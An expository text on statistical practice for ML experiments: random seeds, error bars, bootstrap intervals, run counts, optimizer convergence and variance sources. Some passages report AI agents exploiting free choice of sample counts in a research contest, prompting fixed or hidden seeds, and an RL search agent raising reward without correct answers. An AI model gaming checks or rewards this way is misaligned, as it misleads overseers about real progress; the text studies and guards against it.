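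Large experiments rarely go exactly to plan, so a report should also list the departures and let readers judge whether they matter. Hu and Tang listed several, none of them serious, for the 336 runs that tested their pre-registered hypotheses about self-improvement loops. They wrote the analysis script ten minutes after launch, when 16 runs had finished, and tried it on those 16. Two of their tests pooled results from different experimental settings without allowing for differences between the settings. A version that did allow for them gave p-values of 0.054 and 0.17 and changed no conclusion. One run stalled after a memory failure on the machine driving the experiment, and they repeated it from scratch.

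A plan also makes a negative result harder to hide. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, study how to reward contributors to open research contests, and they trained a small language model many times to measure the noise in such contests. In one experiment, they tested whether two changes to the training code helped each other. Before the first run, they predicted a positive effect with a 95% interval that excluded zero. They trained four versions (neither change, one, the other, or both) with ten seeds each. The prediction failed, and they reported the failure. By their planning calculation, detecting an effect worth 1% of the baseline score would take 132 runs, or 33 per version, so ten seeds may have been too few.

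### Choosing what varies

The report should name the random choices that varied between runs. Someone who trains a model from scratch with the same method will get new starting weights and a new data order, so the runs have to vary both to estimate how likely that person's training is to converge.

Holding some sources of randomness fixed can make a recipe look more consistent than it is. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, trained seven extra language models to find out how much noise affected comparisons between training settings. Different starting weights changed the results quite a lot, but randomness in the training loop had little effect when the starting weights stayed the same. Varying only the training loop would therefore have understated the spread. In Summers and Dinneen's image classifier, by contrast, varying any one source of randomness produced nearly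 the full spread. Seven models are too few to settle how general Thomas's result is, but researchers who vary all the sources together don't need to know.

Repeated tests of one trained model do not count as repeated runs of the training recipe. In *MLToolBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to use diagnostic tools while working on machine-learning tasks, and its success rate rose from 35.6% to 69.2%. Each figure comes from 250 attempts, ten on each of 25 tasks. The researchers state that they did no retraining between attempts, so the 250 attempts are evidence about only one training run.

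### Keeping the runs and drawing the curves

Verma describes the published record of reinforcement learning as the small fraction of runs that worked. To counter this, Verma gives every number in the book an evidence tag and a path to a manifest, a record of how the run was set up. Every run, including those that fail, should have a manifest that lists the seed, settings, hardware and software versions, the score at every checkpoint, and the reason the run ended.

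The plot should show each run as its own thin line, because an average curve can have a shape that no run had. For example, if five runs jump from 0% to 100% at epochs 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 respectively, their average climbs by 20 points every ten epochs and looks like steady learning. At epoch 30 every run is at either 0% or 100%, but someone who saw only the average would expect a half-trained model.

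Many different sets of runs can produce the same shaded band around the average, so the band doesn't show how individual runs behaved. With hundreds of runs, a plot of every curve becomes unreadable. The plot can instead show the median and a few percentiles at each epoch, with a sample of individual curves and all the failed ones on top. The vertical axis has to reach far enough to include the failed runs.

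### What an error bar measures

Papers put three different quantities behind the symbol ±, often without saying which. The standard deviation describes how far apart the runs are. For final scores x₁ to xₙ with mean x̄, it is

s = √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1))

More runs make this estimate more accurate but not systematically smaller, because adding runs does not make an erratic recipe more consistent. The estimate is the starting point for judging how much the next run might differ from the average.

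The standard error, s/√n, measures how precisely n runs estimate the recipe's mean score, and it shrinks as n grows. With 25 runs, it is a fifth of the standard deviation, s, so plotting standard errors without labelling them can make a recipe look five times steadier.

A 95% confidence interval turns the standard error into a range for the mean:

x̄ ± t · s/√n

If many teams repeated the whole experiment and each calculated such an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the recipe's true mean. The multiplier t is close to 1.96 when there are many runs. It is larger when there are few, because s is then a rough estimate. With three runs, t is 4.30, so the interval extends 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the sample mean.

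| Runs | 95% interval for the mean | 95% interval for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ± 9.0 s | 0.45 s to 32 s |
| 3 | ± 2.5 s | 0.52 s to 6.3 s |
| 5 | ± 1.2 s | 0.60 s to 2.9 s |
| 10 | ± 0.72 s | 0.69 s to 1.8 s |
| 20 | ± 0.47 s | 0.76 s to 1.5 s |

These figures assume that the scores are roughly normal. For the three Greek models, the mean is 73.8% and s is 4.4 points, so the interval for the mean runs from 62.9% to 84.7%. The last column shows why the interval for their standard deviation is so wide, from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

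The table also shows why the usual shortcuts give intervals that are too narrow with three seeds. An interval of ±1.96 standard errors, which contains the true mean about 95% of the time for a large sample, contains it only 81% of the time with three seeds. An interval of ±1 standard error contains it 58% of the time.

None of these bars is a range for the next run. If the scores are normal, that range is

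x̄ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

which for the Greek models is 73.8 ± 21.8 points. As n grows, the interval for the mean shrinks towards zero width, but this one only shrinks to about ±1.96 standard deviations. A reader who plans to train the model once needs the wider interval, although papers almost never print it.

### Four good runs and a bad one

Suppose a team decides in advance to do five runs and to count a final score below 70 as a failure. The final scores are 80, 81, 79, 80 and 40.

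| Summary | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean | 72 |
| Median | 80 |
| Interquartile mean | 79.7 |
| Standard deviation | 17.9 |
| Standard error | 8.0 |
| 95% interval for the mean, assuming normal scores | 49.8 to 94.2 |
| Failure rate | 1 in 5, with a 95% interval from 0.5% to 72% |

The mean is 72, but no run scored within seven points of it. The interval for the mean extends to 94, 13 points above the best run, because the formula assumes that scores are spread evenly on both sides of the mean, and these scores may not be.

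The interquartile mean discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. For this recipe, both it and the median are about 80, which fairly describes a typical run but doesn't show that one run collapsed. Reporting the failure rate shows the collapse, but five runs give a very poor estimate of how often the recipe fails. It might fail once in 200 attempts or more than half the time.

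No single number describes such a result adequately. With only five runs, a paper has room to print every score and add that four runs ended between 79 and 81 and one failed. This takes one line and lets readers calculate any summary they prefer.

### Interquartile means, bootstrap intervals and performance profiles

Printing every score becomes impractical when there are dozens of tasks. Reinforcement-learning papers often run an algorithm a few times on each of many games, then report one average. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) examined this practice by training each of several algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games. They found that some conclusions from earlier papers depended on comparing single averages without accounting for their uncertainty.

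"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores, as the main average. Researchers first put the games on a common scale, for instance with a random player at 0 and a human at 1, and then pool the scores from all runs and games. One game with an enormous score can dominate the ordinary mean of this pool. The median of the games' average scores can hide failures, since an algorithm could score zero on almost half of the games without changing it. The interquartile mean resists extreme scores, and because it still uses half of the data, it varies less than the median from one set of runs to another.

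Agarwal and colleagues use the bootstrap to estimate uncertainty. A program draws a new set of scores from the observed ones with replacement, so some scores can appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the average, repeats this thousands of times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of these averages. With several games, it draws separately within each game. The interval then estimates how much the average might vary if someone repeated the runs on the same games, and doesn't cover performance on other games.

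The bootstrap does not assume that scores are normally distributed. In the five-run example, its interval for the mean is about 56 to 80, so it no longer extends far above the best run. The interquartile mean of 79.7 does not reflect the bad run, but its interval of about 53 to 81 does, because many resamples contain that run more than once, which lowers their interquartile means.

However, the bootstrap can't make up for having too few runs. With three runs of one task, a resample has a 1 in 27 chance of drawing the lowest score all three times. That is more than 2.5%, so the 95% interval always runs from the lowest score to the highest. This interval contains the median of all possible runs only 75% of the time. The bootstrap also can't produce a failure if none of the original runs failed. Three successful runs that all score 80 give an interval of zero width, even though the zero-failure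 calculation allows a failure rate of up to 63%.

A performance profile keeps more of the distribution. For every score τ, it plots the share of runs that scored above τ, averaged over tasks. In the five-run example, the profile is 100% for τ below 40, stays at 80% from 40 to just below 79, and reaches zero at 81. The long flat stretch at 80% shows that the runs form two groups. If a run counts as a success when its final score exceeds L, the profile's height at L is the observed success rate.

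The right summary depends on the claim. The interquartile mean with a bootstrap interval suits a comparison of typical performance over many tasks. It is the wrong main statistic for a claim of reliability, because up to a quarter of all runs could collapse without lowering it much. The profile or the failure count is better for that claim. The ordinary mean still makes sense when the scores are money, time or anything else that adds up over many runs, because a bad run then counts in full toward the total.

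### How many runs a comparison needs

To find out whether one recipe beats another, a team has to choose the smallest difference d that it would care about. If each recipe gets n runs and both have standard deviation s, the difference between their mean scores has a standard error of

s · √(2/n)

A standard two-sided test at the 5% level reports a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 of these standard errors. Suppose the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of d. The observed gap will be above d − 0.84 standard errors 80% of the time, so d has to be 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors. Solving for n gives

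n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · s² / d²

runs for each recipe. With s = 5 points, the team needs 16 runs per recipe to detect a gap of 5 points and 98 to detect a gap of 2. Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs. The formula is slightly optimistic for small samples, where one or two extra runs make up the difference.

A comparison with three seeds can detect only large gaps when results vary widely between runs. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the true gap between two recipes would have to be more than 11 points for three runs of each to detect it. Published comparisons with three seeds can still be convincing when runs agree closely. On CIFAR-10, where the standard deviation is about 0.2 points, three runs per recipe would detect a gap of about half a point, and 16 would detect a gap of 0.2 points.

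The least reliable input is s, which the team usually has to guess from a pilot experiment. The three Greek runs give an estimate of 4.4 points for s, so detecting a gap of 5 points would take 13 runs per recipe. At the lower limit for s, 2.3 points, it would take 4 runs, and at the upper limit, 27.7 points, about 480. Ten or more earlier runs of similar recipes are a better basis for s than a three-run pilot.

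The two recipes may also have different spreads, in which case s₁² + s₂² replaces 2s². Zanolini and Le measured standard deviations from 0.011 to 0.112 bits per byte for different versions of their small model. Chance probably accounts for some of this tenfold range, because they had only 26 runs across eight recipes. Even so, the range is a reason not to assume that a new recipe is as steady as the old one.

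Comparing failure rates takes even more runs. A team needs about 75 runs of each recipe to have the same 80% chance of distinguishing one that fails 5% of the time from one that fails 20% of the time.

Sharing seeds between the recipes can reduce the number of runs needed. The team can pair each run of one recipe with a run of the other that has the same starting weights and data order, then analyse the differences within pairs. When the paired scores have correlation ρ, the number of pairs needed is the earlier n multiplied by 1 − ρ, so at ρ = 0.8 the 98 runs per recipe fall to 20. Pairing saves nothing at ρ = 0, and Summers and Dinneen's one-bit experiment suggests that ρ may be close to zero for a fully trained image classifier. The team can estimate ρ from the first few pairs before relying on any saving.

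### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun, which Keller Jordan started, has turned these ideas into a working rule. Contestants try to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight graphics cards. Zanolini and Le count 92 records between May 2024 and August 2026, as the time fell from 45 minutes to about 40 seconds. The median record improved on the previous one by only 1.2%. A contestant could easily gain that much by stopping slightly too early and submitting a lucky run.

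To prevent this, a new record needs enough run logs to show, at a significance level of p < 0.01, that the recipe's mean loss is no higher than 3.28. The rule does not apply to changes that only make the same computation faster. The usual tool is a one-sided t-test, which compares

(3.28 − x̄) / (s/√n)

with a threshold that depends on n. A submission with more runs can pass with a smaller margin.

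The AI company Prime Intellect has used a stricter version of the rule to test AI agents. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 attempts by 18 models to improve the optimizer in a related track, where the goal is to reach the same loss in the fewest training steps. Prime Intellect explains that this track also requires results to clear a statistical noise floor, to stop contestants from hunting for lucky seeds. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times on seeds it could not change and get a mean loss below 3.27859. The company says a recipe that only just reached 3.28 would pass by luck about once in a thousand tries.

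Those figures imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.0013 between runs. With that spread and eight runs, a t-test at the 1% level would typically need a margin of 0.0014, almost the same as the company's margin. With three runs, it would need about 0.005. The public leaderboard had accepted the company's baseline at 3,250 steps, but the baseline needed 3,290 to meet the company's stricter standard.

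The rule concerns the mean, so a recipe can pass even if a fair number of its runs miss the target. If a recipe's true mean were 3.27859 and its runs were normally distributed with that spread, about 14% of them would still end above 3.28. Someone who needed every run to reach 3.28 would have to aim for a lower mean.

Fixing the number of runs keeps submitters from repeating a test until it passes. In the public speedrun, as Zanolini and Le point out, submitters decide how many runs to make and which logs to post. If a recipe's true mean is exactly 3.28 and its owner tries 20 separate batches, the chance that at least one passes at the 1% level is 18%. Prime Intellect introduced its fixed set of eight seeds after models in earlier experiments exploited being able to choose the number of samples. An agent that tries many recipes on the same eight seeds may still end up with one that happens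 to suit them. According to Zanolini and Le, Ren's *Outerloop* (2026), a system for running such research with untrusted agents, avoids this by measuring each submission on a seed that the agent never sees.

Zanolini and Le also measured what happens without a proper threshold. They renamed a variable in the training code, which could not affect the results, and compared one run of the changed code with one fresh run of the original. The changed code performed better in eight of 20 such comparisons, where ten would be expected by chance. Even if a check uses three runs of each version and requires the gain to exceed one standard error of the difference, a useless change passes 16% of the time.

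A change that passes such a check also tends to look better than it is, for the same reason that a peak does. In a simulated contest that credited changes based on the same runs that got them accepted, the credited progress was 2.2 times the real progress. Zanolini and Le recommend measuring accepted changes again on fresh runs and using only those runs to calculate the reported gain. Any research team that tries many ideas and keeps the best can do the same.

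Noise also makes people discard good ideas. If a change improves the mean by one standard deviation, comparing a single run with and without it will show a loss 24% of the time. Prime Intellect reports that weaker models abandoned whole families of ideas after one seed. Stronger models repeated borderline results on three seeds and used eight only when their estimate of the noise justified it. In 62 of about 100 attempts, the agent measured the noise itself rather than trusting the figure in its instructions, and these attempts were concentrated near the top of the results. That doesn't prove that measuring the noise helped, since the more capable models may have been more careful.

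In 42 attempts, the agent also found that repeating a recipe with the same seed changed the loss, but much less than a new seed did. Comparing two recipes on the same seed can therefore reveal a smaller difference than comparing them on different seeds, and several models redesigned their experiments to use this. This is the pairing described above, which works here but might not for Summers and Dinneen's classifier. A comparison on one shared seed still tests only that seed, so the final claim needs several seeds.

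The objection that Bajgar and colleagues raised applies to the company's own ranking of the models. It lists each model's best result, usually after at least three attempts, with the most promising attempt continued for longer. The company acknowledges the large variance, and ranking the models by their typical results could give a different order.

### Safe and risky uses of seeds

More seeds do not help if the claim goes beyond what they vary. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, sorts the ways in which language-processing researchers use seeds into safe and risky ones. In June 2021, Bethard searched a large archive of papers in the field for the phrases "random seed" and "neural network", and classified 85 papers published since 2015:

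| Use of seeds | Bethard's verdict | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Trying several and keeping the best on validation data | safe | 12 |
| Combining models from several seeds into one | safe | 13 |
| Measuring how sensitive training is to the seed | safe | 12 |
| Using one fixed seed throughout | risky | 24 |
| Comparing methods by varying only the seed | risky | 24 |

Of the 85 papers, 48 used random seeds in a risky way. Bethard considers this a conservative estimate, because a paper that never mentions a seed probably used just one and would not have appeared in the search. The count comes from a sample of search results classified by one person, and it is too old to describe practice in 2026.

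Researchers often justify using a single fixed seed by saying that it makes their work reproducible. Bethard replies that it doesn't guarantee reproducibility, and Pham and colleagues' fixed-seed runs confirm this. Bethard also objects that an untuned seed understates what a model can do, and he treats the seed as another setting to optimise, like the learning rate. Optimising the seed is worthwhile for fine-tuning recipes that sometimes fail completely, because validation data will expose the failures, but it may achieve nothing for a well-trained image classifier, given Jordan's results on lucky seeds.

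The last row of the table is more surprising, because many statisticians would call a comparison over several seeds good practice. Bethard argues that running many seeds at one learning rate can show which recipe is better, but not which network design is better. When the claim is about a whole family of models, he recommends drawing all the settings at random, including the seed. To compare the best model of each design, he would tune every setting for both and then resample the test set.

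Both proposals have limits. The result of drawing settings at random depends on the ranges chosen, and a wide range will include many settings that nobody would use. Resampling the test set leaves out the variation between training runs. To assess reliability, a researcher can train one recipe with many seeds and see how often it works. Bethard classes this as a sensitivity analysis, which he considers safe as long as the claim is limited to that recipe.

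Conferences have tried to improve reporting with checklists. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has asked authors about error bars since 2021. In its 2025 checklist, it asks them to state which sources of variation the error bars cover, how they calculated them, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. It also warns against symmetric error bars when the results are not symmetric, which would rule out 72 ± 17.9 as a summary of the five-run example. But authors may answer no to the question about error bars if they give a reason, and NeurIPS accepts the amount of computing required as a reason. A paper based on one computationally demanding run can therefore meet the requirement, provided that the authors disclose that there was only one.

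## What can go wrong even when every run agrees?

If twenty runs with different seeds all settle at the same score, another run with the same data and settings will very likely settle there too. Papers usually make a broader claim about the method itself. The shared score may be poor, or it may depend on the data and settings the runs shared. It may also measure the wrong thing.

### A steady run to the worst answer

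Adam, the most popular optimiser for training neural networks, provides a clean example. It divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so that weights with small gradients still move. For a single weight x with gradient g(t), the update is

m(t) = β₁ · m(t−1) + (1 − β₁) · g(t)

v(t) = β₂ · v(t−1) + (1 − β₂) · g(t)²

x(t+1) = x(t) − η(t) · m(t) / √v(t)

Here m is a running average of the gradients and v is a running average of their squares. The settings β₁ and β₂ lie between 0 and 1 and control how slowly older values lose weight in the two averages.

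Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, built a problem on which Adam fails. The weight x must stay between −1 and 1, and the loss at each step is a straight line whose slope repeats in the pattern C, −1, −1. With C = 3, the losses over three successive steps add up to 3x − x − x = x, so −1 is the best point and +1 the worst. In each cycle, plain gradient descent decreases x by three times the learning rate and increases it by twice the learning rate, so it ends at −1.

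For C = 3, the proof uses β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1. Once v settles into a repeating cycle, √v is 2.86 at the steep step and 1.31 and 1.04 at the two gentle ones. The weight therefore moves left by 1.05 times the learning rate, then right by 0.76 and 0.97 times the learning rate. Each cycle moves it a net 0.68 times the learning rate in the wrong direction, until it reaches +1. This happens because Adam divides each gradient by √v, which the steep gradient makes larger but which shrinks again by the gentle steps.

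This example has no randomness, so every repeat gives the same curve and the same wrong answer. The method also reaches that answer from any other starting point, provided that the sum of the learning rates grows without limit. The average loss levels off at 1/3 per step, although −1/3 was possible. From most starting points, the loss would rise before it levelled off, which would be easy to notice. But in a network with millions of weights, improvements in other weights could hide the rise caused by one weight moving the wrong way.

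Adding randomness doesn't fix the problem. Reddi and colleagues also tried more usual settings, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, with a slope of 1,010 at one step in every 101 and −10 at the rest. Adam went to +1 again, even when the steep slope came at random with a probability of 1%. Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, prove that Adam fails with probability 1 on a similar random problem, so running more seeds would not produce a run that disagreed.

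Reddi and colleagues propose a fix called AMSGrad, which divides by the largest v so far instead of the current one. In the three-step example, the divisor then stays near 2.86, and each cycle moves the weight left by 0.35 times the learning rate, towards the correct answer.

### When Adam does converge

Adam nevertheless trained BERT, GPT-3 and many later models, with settings to which the 2018 theorem applies. *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification on Update Rules* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) explains this by the order in which the problem and the settings are chosen. The theorem fixes β₁ and β₂ first and then constructs a problem on which Adam does not converge with those values, whereas practitioners start with a problem and tune the settings to it.

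For a fixed problem, they prove that Adam approaches the neighbourhood of a critical point (a place where the gradient is zero) if β₂ is large enough and β₁ is below √β₂. The neighbourhood is larger when the gradients are noisier. If every batch's gradient is zero at the same point, as can happen in a network that fits its training data perfectly, Adam reaches a critical point rather than only its neighbourhood. The three-step example is consistent with this result. At β₂ = 0.999, v barely changes within a cycle, and the weight moves left by 0.52 times the learning rate.

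The same paper proves that Adam can diverge to infinity when β₂ is small. When Zhang and colleagues tried 2,500 combinations of β₁ and β₂, the error in the bad region was about 70 times as high as elsewhere on a simple convex problem, but only about 1.4 times as high on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Even the positive theorem doesn't guarantee a good score, because a critical point can be a poor solution.

The earlier counterexamples needed β₁ below √β₂, and slopes that grew as the settings approached 1. Heilman and Mohanty gave a counterexample for every fixed pair of settings, with slopes of 2 + δ, −1 and −1, where δ is a small positive number that depends on the settings. The result extends to AdamW, the version of Adam common in language-model training, and to Muon, a newer optimiser.

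The harm depends on δ. With β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.999, a short calculation shows that the weight drifts the wrong way only if δ is below about 0.00075. In that case, the average loss per step is at most 0.0005 above the best possible. With these settings, the example from Reddi and colleagues does fail to converge, but the effect is negligible in practice. Larger failures need rarer and steeper gradients, which they consider realistic when a few batches carry most of the information.

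### What the seeds leave fixed

Ordinary experiments have a milder form of the same weakness, because a new seed changes very little. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos reseeded their Greek model, they changed only the starting values of a small added set of weights and the order of the data. Any error from the training texts, settings, number of steps or test questions would have affected all three runs.

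These fixed choices limit what extra seeds can show, just as a single seed limits what extra epochs can show. Suppose the choices shift every run by the same amount, and this shift has a standard deviation of γ across the choices the researchers might have made. If τ is again the standard deviation between seeds, the mean of k seeds estimates the method's average with a standard error of √(γ² + τ²/k). If n experiments each redraw both the choices and the seed, the standard error of their mean is √((γ² + τ²)/n). Unlimited seeds with the choices fixed are therefore only as precise as 1 + τ²/γ² such experiments, which is two experiments if the choices matter as much as the seeds.

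In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured these contributions on five tasks, including CIFAR-10, two language tasks and a problem from immunology. They varied one source at a time, 200 times each. To vary the data, they drew new training sets from the original one with replacement and tested on the items left out. For tuning, they instead repeated the whole search for good settings 20 times, with up to 200 trials per search.

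Resampling the data produced the most variance. Starting weights generally produced less than half as much, and data order and repeating the search for settings each produced about as much as starting weights. Much of the variance from resampling probably comes from the test items rather than the training examples, since a simple formula for the noise of a finite test set predicted the size of that variance well in the three classification tasks.

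They then tested how well repeated runs estimate a method's average performance. When they varied only the starting weights, 100 runs gave no better an estimate than two fully independent experiments, even on the most favourable task. When they varied everything except the tuning, 100 runs gave an estimate as good as that from between two and 100 independent experiments, depending on the task. This approach took 21 hours of computation, compared with 1,070 hours for repeating the tuning every time.

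The choice of task can also change a conclusion. In *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019) trained ten image-classification networks with ten seeds each on six data sets. The ranking of the networks changed a lot from seed to seed on MNIST but was steadier on CIFAR-100, so a researcher who used only CIFAR-100 could have become confident in a ranking that the other data sets didn't support.

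One of their comparisons tested a redesigned version of ResNet, a standard image network, whose inventors had reported that it beat the original. The redesign did better on average over the six data sets, but the original was sometimes better on CIFAR-10, and the two were about equal on CIFAR-100 and on a small version of ImageNet. This doesn't refute the inventors' report, because the networks in it were mostly much deeper. It suggests that the advantage depends on depth, data or both, which repeated seeds at one depth on one data set could not have revealed.

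More recent measurements show that no fixed ranking of the sources holds everywhere:

- *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) adapted speech models with three seeds at each of three compression settings. For the performance gap between ethnic groups, the seed explained 85.3% of the variance and compression 8.3%. For gender and age, compression explained 87.5% and 90.8%.
- *The FID Lottery* (2026) studied an image generator with a standard measure of image quality. The standard deviation between runs was 0.438 when everything random varied, 0.336 for the noise used in training, 0.294 for starting weights and 0.221 for data order. Varying data order alone would have shown only half of the spread.
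- *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained language models with 300 million weights. The loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082 with both starting weights and data order varied, 0.0076 with only the former and 0.0072 with only the latter. With five runs per figure, these differences are well within chance.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of varying a setting while keeping one seed. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) first found that a larger training set lowered a model's error. At seed 42, going from 2,000 to 2,348 examples improved the score by 0.010, and the 95% interval, which accounted only for the choice of test items, excluded zero. The effect did not hold consistently across seeds. Going from 2,000 to 2,600 examples changed the error by −0.001, +0.005, −0.001 and −0.014 for four seeds.

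### Rankings that reverse before training ends

Training length is another choice that all the seeds share, and it especially affects comparisons. In the earlier toy model, with one noisy weight and one slow one, the average loss after 3,000 steps is 0.054 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.050 at 0.01, so the lower rate is ahead. If both runs then quickly cut their rates to almost zero, the noise disappears and only the slow weight's share of the loss remains. That share is about 0.027 for the run that started at 0.1 and 0.047 for the other, so the ranking reverses. Repeating the comparison with a thousand seeds, all stopped at step 3,000, would only have made the wrong ranking seem more certain.

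In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) report such reversals in language models. They compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. The loss curves of different optimisers could cross several times while the learning rate was falling. Changing one setting, such as weight decay, could also make the loss fall faster early on but then level off too high. They recommend comparing optimisers only at the end of the planned training.

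Their results also changed with the amount of data and the size of the model. Muon was the best optimiser at one to four times the usual reference amount of training text, which is about 20 tokens per weight, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. In the smallest models, AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much data as the best alternatives to reach the same loss, but at 1.2 billion weights it needed only about 1.1 times as much.

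Tuning mattered even more than model size. Researchers often compare new optimisers with AdamW run at settings taken from GPT-3. For a model with 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate in those settings made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as many that papers have claimed for new optimisers over AdamW. In such a comparison, the new optimiser could do better on every seed only because AdamW was badly tuned.

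Even careful studies can disagree for similar reasons. A comparison by Semenov and colleagues, also from 2025, ranked two variants of Adam above Muon, while Wen and colleagues found that Muon beat one of them, Mars. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov and colleagues used at most 0.1 million tokens per batch in their most heavily tuned experiments, while Wen and colleagues used at least 0.4 million. For the larger experiments, Wen and colleagues point to differences in tuning. Their explanation is preliminary, but the role of batch size is plausible because averaging gradients helps most when small batches make them noisy.

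### A steady reward and falling accuracy

All the runs can also reach the same score on a metric that doesn't measure what the researcher wants. Verma describes a language model trained with reinforcement learning to answer questions using a search tool. Its reward was the sum of five parts. One was F1, the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Another rewarded answers supported by the retrieved text, and the other three penalized excessive searching, repeated queries and badly formed tool calls.

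Verma reports that the reward held at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers on separate questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. According to the log, those accuracies are from steps 500 and 1,000, and the reward was still rising at step 500, so "held" is a slight simplification. At step 1,000, about 88% of answers counted as supported by the retrieved text. The run broke down at step 1,302. Verma suspected that the limit on answer length caused this and doubled it, but training collapsed again.

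Verma's explanation is that the model could earn the four other parts of the reward whether or not its answer was correct. The total reward stays level whenever a gain in one part offsets a loss in another, and good search behaviour was easier to learn than correct answers. If that is right, more seeds would probably have produced the same result, because every run would have had the same incentive.

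The remedy was to multiply the behavioural parts by a factor that depends on correctness:

reward = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · (behavioural parts)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The factor is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at F1 = 0.5 and 0.73 at F1 = 1. Verma reports that the model then stopped raising its reward by getting worse.

This is one practitioner's record, and the size of the fall is uncertain. Verma also notes that two evaluations of a later version of the same agent, with 500 questions per data set, averaged 30.8% and 23.1%. That unexplained 7.7-point gap is larger than the 6.9-point fall, so the fall is convincing only if both checkpoints went through the same evaluation.

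A second search-agent experiment shows the same mismatch without a collapse. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared three rewards, one of which gave 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format. That version reached the highest training reward, 0.358, but the lowest rate of exact answers during training, 20.5%. Rewarding only exact answers gave a training reward of 0.216 and a rate of 21.6%. The accuracies are too close to rank the methods, but someone looking only at the rewards would see a large difference. Plotting accuracy on separate questions beside the reward is an easy way to catch both problems.

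### Matching the claim to what varied

No study can vary everything. Five options each for the training sample, settings, task, model size and training length make 3,125 combinations, or 31,250 runs with ten seeds each. In their 2019 study, Bouthillier and colleagues used as much computation as training more than 7,000 networks for 120 epochs, but they used each data set as provided and searched for settings only once per network and data set. They list both choices as limitations.

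A researcher can cover a range of conditions without testing every combination by giving each of twenty runs a different seed, a different sample of the training data and settings drawn from a stated range. This takes about as much compute as twenty runs that differ only in seed. If all twenty succeed, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is still 14%, but it applies to the whole range of conditions. The 2021 study recommends varying as many sources of variation as possible for this reason. If a few of the mixed runs fail, however, the results won't show which condition caused the failures, so the researcher would have to repeat the failing combinations with new seeds.

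Runs and data sets need separate counts. Twenty successful seeds on each of three data sets make 60 successful runs, but only three observations about data sets. By the zero-failure formula, the method could still fail on up to 63% of data sets. Even that limit assumes that the three are a random sample of the data sets the method is meant for, which benchmark data sets rarely are.

When more runs are unaffordable, the researcher can narrow the claim instead:

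| What varied between runs that all succeeded | What the agreement supports |
|---|---|
| Seeds | this recipe works on this data set, at these settings and this length |
| Seeds and training samples | the recipe works on similar data of the same size |
| Seeds and the search for settings | the method works on this task with this way of tuning it |
| Seeds and data sets | the method works on these data sets, and perhaps on others like them |
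| Seeds, model sizes and training lengths | the method works within the tested ranges |

For the small image classifier, "the method converges reliably" might be narrowed to "in 20 of 20 runs with different seeds, this recipe reached 93% on CIFAR-10 by epoch 150 and stayed above 92.5% until epoch 200". Another researcher can test this narrower claim, and a failure on other photographs would not contradict it. Bouthillier and colleagues consider such failures useful because they show where a broad claim must be limited, for example to small data sets or a certain type of image.

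Researchers can still make claims outside the tested range if they label them as predictions. Wen and colleagues tested models with up to 1.2 billion weights, then fitted a curve to the losses of 16 runs and extended it to 7 billion. The extended curve predicts that Muon will do slightly worse than AdamW at the reference amount of data.
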